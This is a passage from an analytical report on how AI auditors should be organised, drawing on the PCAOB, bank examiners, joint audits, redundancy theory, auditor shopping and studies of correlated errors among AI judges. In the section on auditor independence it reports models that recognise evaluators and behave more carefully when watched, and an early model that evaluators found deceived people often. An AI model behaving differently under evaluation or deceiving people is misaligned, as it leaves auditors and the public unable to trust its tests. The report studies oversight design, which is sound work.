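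Without a central authority, separate bodies can work against one another for years. To protect the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies from 1987 to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to amend the protocol to address this. AI companies could face similar contradictions if one authority told them to keep users' conversations so that auditors could look for misuse, and another told them to delete those conversations to protect privacy.

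Cihon and colleagues argue, however, that central institutions are slow to set up and brittle once established. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target. If it fails, everything that depends on it fails too, and if it performs badly, it can block a better alternative.

Yet Cihon and colleagues also point out that having many institutions can favour the powerful, who can afford to send representatives to every meeting. A large AI company could easily lobby 12 bodies, while a consumer group with two employees might manage one. This counts against the claim that several AI auditors would be harder to capture than a single regulator.

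Some of these lessons don't apply within a country. States can refuse to join an international body, so its founders may have to weaken the rules to attract members. A national regulator can bind every company that does business in its country. Cihon and colleagues think the details of an institution's design matter more than whether it is centralized.

### The overseer of American auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. After the scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the private firms that audit listed companies. It works as follows:

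1. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company.
2. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick a sample of audits and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.
3. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to object. The board then publishes the final report, without naming the clients and without its criticisms of the firm's quality controls.
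4. The board can fine firms and auditors, or bar them from auditing listed companies.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises the board and can review its findings. The board's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which gives some idea of what it costs to supervise auditors properly. California's register of AI auditors will be a start, but a register only lists who may do audits without assessing how well they do them.

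There is reasonably good evidence that the board's inspections improved audits. Part of an auditor's job is to assess a client's *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Defond and Lennox report in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) that when inspectors found more deficiencies in this work, auditors went on to issue more adverse opinions about their clients' controls.

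The effect seems to depend on whether inspectors find fault. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Daniel Aobdia, who spent two years working at the board and used its inspection data. After inspectors criticised a firm's work for a client, the firm spent more time on that client's later audits and did them better. After an audit passed, the firm spent fewer hours on that client and the quality of its work fell. An overseer of AI auditors might therefore do better to make its inspections hard to predict, so that a firm never assumes it has passed for good.

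*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compares the board's reports with earlier peer reviews. The board's reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones on several measures, such as how often clients later had to correct their accounts, but the study found no evidence that the peer reviews did. This counts against the idea that competing auditors will expose one another. However, the peer reviewers all belonged to the same profession, and a mixture of public bodies, charities and companies might be more critical of one another.

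### Whether investors noticed

Better audits don't automatically produce trust, so Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked for signs that investors believed company accounts more once inspections began. Their measure was the *earnings response coefficient*, which is *b* in

change in share price = a + b × (reported earnings − expected earnings).

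An unexpectedly good profit moves the share price more when investors trust the accounts than when they doubt them, so greater trust means a larger *b*.

Many things changed after Enron, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have isolated the effect of inspections. The researchers instead relied on inspections starting at different times for different auditors. They compared American companies with foreign companies on the same stock exchanges, whose auditors the board had not yet inspected. They also compared clients of small American auditors, where the board phased in inspections over three years. In both comparisons *b* rose significantly, mainly for profitable companies.

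This is some of the best evidence that a single public overseer can increase trust in private auditors, and it is based on how people invested rather than on what they said in polls. But one of the researchers was a research fellow at the board and another was an adviser, and the study doesn't show that the benefits exceeded the costs. A bigger problem for AI is that investors differ from most of the public. Many of them read accounts for a living, and they lose money if they trust the wrong ones. Someone whose job application goes through screening software doesn't have the training or time to assess it.

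### Is an overseer the opposite of polycentric governance?

The Ostroms' definition allows a central mechanism for settling conflicts, and an overseer of AI auditors could be one. If two auditors disagreed about a model, the overseer could examine both audits, explain publicly which was wrong, and tell other auditors to change their methods.

The overseer would be one strong centre among several if auditors could still choose their own methods and publish their findings, and state attorneys general could still investigate and sue. But if the overseer set every audit method and only it could punish anyone, private auditors would be little more than its contractors, however many there were.

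The PCAOB lies in between. It writes auditing standards and inspects firms, but the SEC can also punish auditors, investors can sue them, and the states license accountants. The audits themselves overlap little, since a company normally hires one firm, and four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. Most advocates of overlap in AI want several enforcers too, but they also want more than one auditor per company.

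The disagreement is therefore less about having an overseer than about whether anyone else should be able to step in when it fails.

### Whether people trust single agencies

Some advocates of polycentric governance doubt that a single regulator can earn public trust. Decades of polls can help test this, because many countries put one agency in charge of a whole field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which medicines can go on sale in the United States. Gallup (2024) has asked Americans since 2003 how good a job various federal agencies are doing. The table gives the percentage who answered "excellent" or "good" for the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The CDC mainly gives advice, while the other three regulate.

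| Year | FDA | CDC | EPA | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | not asked | 66% | 39% | 53% |
| 2009 | 38% | 61% | 42% | 30% |
| 2013 | 45% | 60% | 41% | 33% |
| 2017 | 46% | 66% | 46% | 49% |
| 2019 | 44% | 64% | 43% | 48% |
| 2021 | 40% | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| 2024 | 34% | 40% | 32% | 32% |

Gallup's figure for the FDA never reaches 50%, but a person can think the agency does an "only fair" job and still take the medicines it approves. In September 2024, when Gallup's figure was 34%, another survey found that 73% of Americans were confident that the FDA gave trustworthy information about public health (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Confidence in an agency's information is closer to trust than a rating of its work is, and the answers suggest that Americans trusted a single agency quite a lot.

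Several of the large falls followed visible failures. The Federal Reserve's rating dropped after the financial crisis of 2008, and the CDC's dropped during the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA's rating had fallen earlier. Reuters Events' *Is the FDA losing its public credibility?* reports that 56% of Americans said in 2004 that the agency did a good or excellent job. That September, the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, an FDA-approved painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks. By 2006, only 36% gave the agency a good or excellent rating for ensuring that medicines were safe and effective (MM+M, 2006). The polls can't prove what caused these falls, but the timing suggests that the failures contributed, and the chairman of the Harris Poll also linked the FDA's ratings to stories like Vioxx.

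When people trust an agency less after it fails, their trust is following the evidence, as O'Neill would want, so the loss is no argument against having a single agency. The more recent losses are harder to defend this way. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that the FDA's rating fell another seven points in a year, to a record low, and that each party's supporters tend to change their opinion of federal agencies when the presidency changes hands.

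The clearest case is the CDC, whose leadership changed under the second Trump administration. The share of Americans who trusted its health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, according to *One Year In* (2026), by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats but rose only from 63% to 67% among Republicans. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the personal beliefs of federal health leaders had too much influence on their agencies' recommendations.

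Britain's experience is more encouraging. In the 1990s the agriculture ministry both promoted farming and oversaw food safety, and its handling of mad cow disease badly damaged public confidence. In April 2000 the government gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. Two years later, a minister told Parliament that 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and that about 80% of those trusted it (Hansard, 2002). In a survey that ended in early 2025, 78% of people who knew at least a little about the agency trusted it to do its job, and 1% distrusted it (Food Standards Agency, *F&Y2 Wave 10 Chapter 1*).

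These figures come from the agency's own surveys and depend on the question asked. In 2010, when respondents rated the agency on a seven-point scale, only 50% rated it as an organisation they could trust. In *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, Atkinson (2010) warned that the wording probably explained some of the fluctuation in the results. Even so, most people who know the agency still trust it after 25 years, which is enough to refute the claim that a single regulator can never earn trust.

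The same tracker gives some support to the argument about recognition. In 2010, 85% of people had heard of the Food Standards Agency, but only 28% had heard of the Meat Hygiene Service, which inspected slaughterhouses. Local councils did most of the inspections in restaurants and shops. People who knew of the agency could rely on the system without knowing who carried out the inspections. The public might similarly rely on AI auditors they had never heard of if a well-known overseer stood behind them.

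### When the authority itself fails

The polycentrists' strongest reply is that whoever controls a single checking body controls all the checking. Recent events at the PCAOB show why they worry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) recounts how the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. In August 2026 the board reported that its 2025 inspections of the four largest firms had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits examined, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023.

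The firms may really have improved, as they had in the previous round, but the earlier trend pointed to a figure of 14% to 17%. The article suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though it describes this as speculation. The law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firms improved or the regulator was captured, since either would produce the same published figure.

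The board has also moved to reduce other oversight. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represented investors. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

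Supporters of a single authority can answer that a legislature should protect it from politicians, for instance by giving its members fixed terms and the authority its own income. Congress gave the PCAOB both, with five-year terms and funding mostly from fees on listed companies, but the SEC still replaced nearly all of the members. Stronger protection might work, but an authority that no elected official can control would be harder to reform after a failure, and ease of reform was one of the reasons for having a single authority.

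Some people will also distrust any body that belongs to the government of the day, and a single authority leaves them no alternative. Americans who lost faith in the CDC had other health agencies to rely on. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 66% still trusted their state health department and 70% their local one. Those figures had fallen by 14 and 12 points, compared with 27 for the CDC, so a failure at the top does reduce trust in the bodies around it, but by much less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, nearly four times as many people would take the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association, as would take the CDC's.

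However, an alternative is useful only if people are willing to follow it. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports from the same survey that if the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed about whether a vaccine was safe, 34% of people would accept the association's recommendation and 15% the CDC's. About half picked neither. Independent AI auditors could likewise give people an alternative when they stop trusting a regulator, but if the auditors and the regulator contradicted each other, many people might stop listening to any of them.

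## Whether several auditors find more than one

In 1969 Martin Landau, an American scholar of public administration, defended duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The paper opens with an emergency landing, in which the pilot of Landau's plane got down safely despite a rudder problem by using other parts of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they contain so many spare ways of doing the same job, and that reformers who abolished every overlap between government agencies were removing similar backups.

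Duplication can also expose mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) applies Landau's argument to rockets. The US Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) recommend that independent experts look for failures that could destroy a whole programme, and that organisations add backups only at those points. The Boeing 747, for example, has three inertial navigation systems. For AI, this would favour several auditors for the gravest risks of frontier models, and perhaps only one for a company's paperwork.

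### The arithmetic

Suppose an AI model has a serious fault and each auditor has a hypothetical 0.6 chance of finding it. Three auditors examine the model independently, so one auditor's failure to find the fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.064 = 0.936. Each additional auditor costs about as much as the last and reduces the chance that everyone misses the fault by 60%. Landau described this as arithmetic increases in redundancy that yield geometric increases in reliability.

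Now suppose that the three auditors use the same methods, so none of them can detect a fifth of serious faults. Each auditor still finds 60% of all serious faults, so each must find 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% of the detectable ones. The probability that all three miss a detectable fault is 0.25³ = 0.016, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.984. Because only four-fifths of serious faults are detectable, the three auditors together find 0.8 × 0.984 = 79% of all serious faults.

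One auditor who used those methods and searched three times, with fresh staff each time, would also reach 0.79. In this example, hiring three firms that use the same methods is no better than buying more hours from one of them. Separate auditors add to what one could find only if their methods differ.

Auditors may also relax because they know that others are checking. If each of three auditors has only a 0.25 chance of finding a fault, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 for one careful auditor. They would have to relax a great deal, though, since three auditors with a 0.27 chance each still do slightly better than the careful one.

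So far, the fault becomes public as soon as one auditor finds it. If the company can choose to publish only the most favourable report, the fault becomes public only when all three auditors find it, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. Each extra auditor then lowers that probability, because the company has one more chance of getting a clean report. The White House Accord, which doesn't require companies to publish anything, would allow this.

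The three independent auditors disagree in 72% of cases. They all find the fault in 21.6% of cases and all miss it in 6.4%. The table gives the results for each set of assumptions.

| Probability that | Three independent auditors | Three with a shared blind spot | Three who relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one finds the fault | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| at least two find it | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
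| all three find it | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| they disagree | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The "at least two" row applies when a regulator acts only if most of the auditors report a fault. Three independent auditors then have a 0.65 probability of detecting a fault, hardly more than the 0.6 for one auditor alone. But acting on any single report has a drawback too, because auditors sometimes report faults that don't exist. If each does so for one sound model in ten, at least one of the three will raise a false alarm for 27% of sound models.

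Auditors with a shared blind spot also disagree less often than independent ones (45% of the time, compared with 72%). A set of auditors whose reports usually match may therefore look more dependable while finding fewer faults.

### Banks with two examiners

American banking offers one of the best chances to compare two examiners of the same institution. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's supervisors and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most healthy, smaller banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a schedule, a bank in trouble cannot pick the more lenient examiner.

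In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The ratings run from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

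When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses. Some of these figures began to shift in the two quarters before the examiners arrived. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the likelihood by 40%. State examiners had probably been overlooking or excusing real problems.

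State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and more lenient in states that spent less on training them. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

So two examiners with the same rules can reach different conclusions about the same bank, and a second examiner is useful only if they can. But the examiners took turns, so the study doesn't show how often one would have caught what the other missed in the same set of books.

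Another comparison comes closer to testing two examiners against one. Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period; afterwards they took turns. Agarwal and colleagues followed the banks for two years before and after the change, and matched them with similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Under the rotation, ratings became more favourable and banks reported a smaller share of bad loans, which might mean that two examiners at once find more than one at a time. However, the change also halved the visits from federal examiners, who were tougher, and the researchers attribute the effect to that. A federal examiner who came every year might have done just as well alone.

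Two of the study's four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors commented on an early draft (CSBS 2012), so they were judging their own employer against its state counterparts. The later failures of leniently rated banks make it hard to attribute the results to bias alone.

Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008 even though two federal agencies oversaw it. A congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on the agencies' inconsistent oversight, which delayed any correction.

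### Two auditors for one set of accounts

France has long required listed companies to have two auditors, who sign a joint opinion on the accounts. Denmark did the same until 2005. In *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit*, Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied whether non-financial listed companies in Denmark with two auditors paid more and had better audits between 2002 and 2010.

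Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so the study used *abnormal accruals* as an indirect measure. Accruals are amounts a company books before any money changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't yet paid for. They are abnormal if the company's circumstances don't explain them, and large ones suggest that managers have manipulated the profits. Joint audits cost more, but the study found no significant link between having two auditors and smaller abnormal accruals.

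This is weak evidence against overlapping AI auditors. Abnormal accruals are an indirect measure, and a real effect could be too small to show up in a country with few listed companies. Joint auditors also usually divide the work. H2A, France's audit regulator, notes in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that Danish law had no specific rule for dividing it. If one firm examined the sales and the other the debts, neither repeated the other's search, and Landau's arithmetic would not apply.

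In theory, two auditors might also do worse than one. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents an economic model in which a big firm and a small one audit the same company. Each can rely on evidence the other paid to collect, so both have less reason to collect their own, and the combined evidence can be worse than a single auditor's.

The favourable findings also have problems. *Joint audit series, Part 3*, published by Mazars, an audit firm that promotes joint audits, cites a Swedish study in which companies that chose to have two auditors had better credit ratings and a lower forecast risk of insolvency. But well-run companies may be more willing to pay for a second auditor. Mazars also cites a French study in which one of the four largest firms paired with a smaller firm did better than two of the largest together. That fits badly with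 Deng and colleagues' worry about unequal partners, although the study compares pairs with other pairs, not with a single auditor. A smaller firm may contribute more if it works differently from a large one.

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) considers the evidence unclear. IFAC's *Joint Audit* reports that in 2017, for all but the largest companies, audits cost 10% to 28% more in France, which requires joint audits, than in Britain, which doesn't. The countries differ in other ways too, but a second auditor obviously costs money, and accounting research has not reliably shown what benefit it brings.

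### When extra guards reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the argument at length. Sagan gives three reasons.

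One way redundancy can fail is through a *common-mode error*, a single fault that disables all the backups together. Even airliners, Landau's model of reliability, have had such errors. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a DC-10 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems at once, which its designers had considered practically impossible. Extra parts can even introduce these errors. An extra engine may keep a plane flying, but it may also explode and destroy the others. Similarly, each extra auditor with a copy of an AI model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

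Another is *social shirking*. Guards, unlike mechanical backups, know about one another, and they may pay less attention when they think a colleague will. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 1 − 0.4² = 84% effective together. Three guards together are 83% effective, four 76%, five 56% and six 0%.

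Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the rocket's maker, wanted to postpone the launch but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold disabled both rings, and the shuttle exploded. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch or by a gradual acceptance of risk at NASA, so overcompensation may be only one cause. An AI company could make the same mistake by releasing a model early because several auditors were going to check it anyway.

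Sagan's figures for guards are illustrative, and Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed how much the result depends on them. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 percentage points, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn found no public data on which version is closest to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated Sagan's three ideas and found support for two, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

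Bunn also thought extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them the confidence to fight. Similarly, a small audit firm may hesitate to accuse a powerful AI company on its own, but it has good reason to speak up if it expects another auditor to report the same fault.

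### How independent AI auditors are

AI auditors can miss the same things because they depend on the same few companies for access. A system that a company hides from one auditor will probably stay hidden from the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies sometimes do not disclose who their evaluators were, and argues that a mature system needs a large and diverse pool of qualified auditors.

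The existing pool of experts is small. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the team that developed the model, and that work done in a role without a match cannot be audited. Auditors who recruit these experts from the same few laboratories and run the same public benchmarks are likely to miss the same problems.

A model can mislead all its auditors in the same way. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised whom they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. If a model is more careful with anyone who seems to work on AI, ten auditors could all be testing only this more careful behaviour. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies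 that random samples of real conversations don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

Auditors also increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. In *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark argues that people can't keep up with the volume of material without this help, but warns that models trained on similar data may repeat one another's biases. Researchers have measured this problem much better than shared blind spots among human auditors.

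Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted ones. The main test used ten judges, made from five freely available models with two styles of instruction each. To find out how much independent evidence they provided, the researchers used the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

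where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and every judge counts fully. If they always err together, *ρ* is 1 and all of them count as one. Here *ρ* was 0.206, so the ten judges counted as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

Leading models' errors overlapped even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But *ρ* was 0.56, so together they counted as only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

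The effective number measures independent evidence, not accuracy, and a majority vote of these three models was still right 93% of the time. Weaker models could still add independent evidence. When the researchers added five of the freely available judges to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, this raised the majority vote's accuracy from 67% to 71%. Likewise, a less capable auditor who makes different mistakes may be more useful than a second excellent one who makes the same mistakes as the first.

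The problem seems to grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. An AI judge also tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

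*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Three audit firms with different owners, staff and sources of income could therefore still miss the same problems because each bought its testing software from one of a few AI companies.

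Comparing two evaluators of the same model is more useful when each reports separately, because joint tests, like those the American and British institutes ran in 2024, make it harder to tell what each would have found alone. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic's own tests of that version had found much the same. This agreement makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't rule out faults that both missed, and one of the two evaluators was the developer.

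### An experiment with planted faults

To settle how many guards a site needs, Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already hold, in which both sides carry a version of laser-tag weapons. Auditors of AI could face an equivalent test. Researchers would plant serious faults in copies of a model and in a company's safety records, and then randomly assign each case to one of four groups:

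- one auditor with a normal budget
- one auditor with three times that budget
- three auditors who don't know about one another
- three auditors who know that the others are checking too.

Every auditor would submit a report before seeing anyone else's. If three auditors who were unaware of one another beat the single auditor with the triple budget, the gain would come from their differences and not just from extra work. If they also beat the three who knew about one another, that would show that auditors relax when they know others are checking, and that this is a real problem. The researchers should include some models without faults, so that an auditor couldn't do well by reporting a fault every time. About 80 planted faults in each group should usually be enough to tell a detection rate of 0.94 from one of 0.79.

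Ordinary audits could provide a cheaper estimate of the total number of faults, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two auditors each find 60 faults in the same set of models, and 36 of these are the same. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 faults. But suppose 20 of the 100 faults are invisible to both auditors. If each independently finds 60 of the other 80, they will have 45 in common on average. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which leaves out the 20 faults that neither could see.

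Planted faults would expose some of these blind spots, but researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. So they would also need to follow models after release, record each serious fault found and check which auditors had missed it. Californian officials could begin by matching the incident reports they already receive with any outside tests the models had passed.

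## Whether auditors chosen by their clients go easy on them

An auditor who finds a fault still has to report it, and the report may displease the client who pays for the audit. Auditor shopping, in which companies hire the auditors they expect to be lenient, makes this problem worse without any bribe or explicit threat. Each new auditor gives companies another option. Strict auditors lose business, so they relax their standards or leave the market.

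Suppose auditors' chances of reporting a serious fault range evenly from 0 to 100%, and a company knows which auditors are lenient. With only one auditor, the chance is 50% on average. If the company can pick the more lenient of two, the average falls to 33%, and with four to pick from, to 20%. Landau's arithmetic gave the opposite result because all of his auditors examined the same model, whereas here the company picks one.

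Reputation could discourage leniency. A clean report from an auditor known to be lenient does little to convince people, so a company that wants its reports believed might pay more for a strict auditor. Whether this outweighs the incentive to go easy on clients depends on who reads the reports and what they can find out. There is evidence on this from several industries.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

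In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made these changes:

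- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent agencies recheck a random selection of the reports.
- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to cluster there. Duflo and colleagues found that under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and far fewer plants passed because of false readings. The plants then polluted less.

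The drop in pollution is the most important result, because the reform could have made the reports more honest without changing how the plants behaved. The comparison was also randomised, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on auditors.

However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the rechecks or the bonus. A chimney is also easier to recheck than an AI company, because a second team can measure the same smoke, while there may be no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Planting faults to see whether auditors find them could partly make up for this.

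### A third credit-rating agency

Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, long dominated the business, and legislators and regulators called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, grew.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch gained market share. The ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, and less closely matched to the interest rates that investors demanded. The agencies therefore seem to have raised ratings because they had become more generous, rather than because borrowers had become safer.

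This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned Fitch's customers at random. Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) tries to correct for this problem.

The evidence from government credit ratings is more mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings by four agencies between 2000 and 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have rated leniently to win business. The larger agencies may have decided that a reputation for strictness was worth more than matching a lenient newcomer. The study also found that pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to inflate ratings.

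### Garages that test cars

Most American states license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. New York State fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could still attract drivers by passing their cars.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests conducted at 11,423 New York facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing them was expensive because garages also did repairs. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of such a bill was typically gross profit. An AI auditor that also sells consulting to its clients would face much the same risk of losing other business if it failed them.

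Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing its test by 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, this means a garage with one more rival nearby passed about one in 100 of the cars it should have failed. The effect is small, but other results suggest it came from competition for customers. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. Competition also made little difference to whether luxury cars passed, and their owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

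Chile is a better test because its government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when a competitor entered. Pass rates at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their emissions pass rates rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. The increase began at least six months before the new firm opened, which suggests that the existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

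The change was largest where the number of firms rose from one to two, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the effect in New York was small. If most garages in a crowded market are already lenient, one more can add little leniency. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect, although many readings there clustered close to zero or just below the legal limits.

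Air pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a competitor. That is a large increase to attribute to a change in vehicle inspections, and a Californian study found that repairing cars after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality. The pass rates are therefore firmer evidence than the pollution figures.

Lenient inspection was still better than none. The researchers roughly estimated that vehicle emissions in Santiago were 31% higher than they would have been with a single inspection firm, and that without inspections they would have been 56% above that level. On these figures, competition eliminated a little over half of the programme's benefit. Audits of AI companies by auditors they choose could likewise be worth having, even if they are much weaker than they should be.

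### When rivalry might raise standards

Competition between auditors should do less harm when someone other than the audited company decides which auditors to trust. Forest certification may be an example. A timber company may need a label that retailers and environmental groups respect, so a scheme with weak rules could attract producers but lose buyers. Rival schemes would then have a reason to tighten their rules.

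But the schemes write the rules and auditors apply them, so a scheme could tighten its rules to impress buyers while the auditors, whom timber companies still chose, overlooked breaches. Barahona and colleagues list forestry and fishing among the industries where other researchers have documented problems like those in Chile.

A hospital that buys an AI system, or an insurer that will pay for its mistakes, could be as demanding as a careful timber retailer, asking who did the audit and refusing reports from auditors it doesn't trust. A job applicant rejected by hiring software has no such influence, so a market that rewards strict auditors of business software might still neglect the people the software makes decisions about.

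### What should earn an auditor its fee

A government that chose the auditors would still have to decide what to reward. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han argue that paying auditors for each fault they find would backfire, even though it seems an obvious way to make them search thoroughly.

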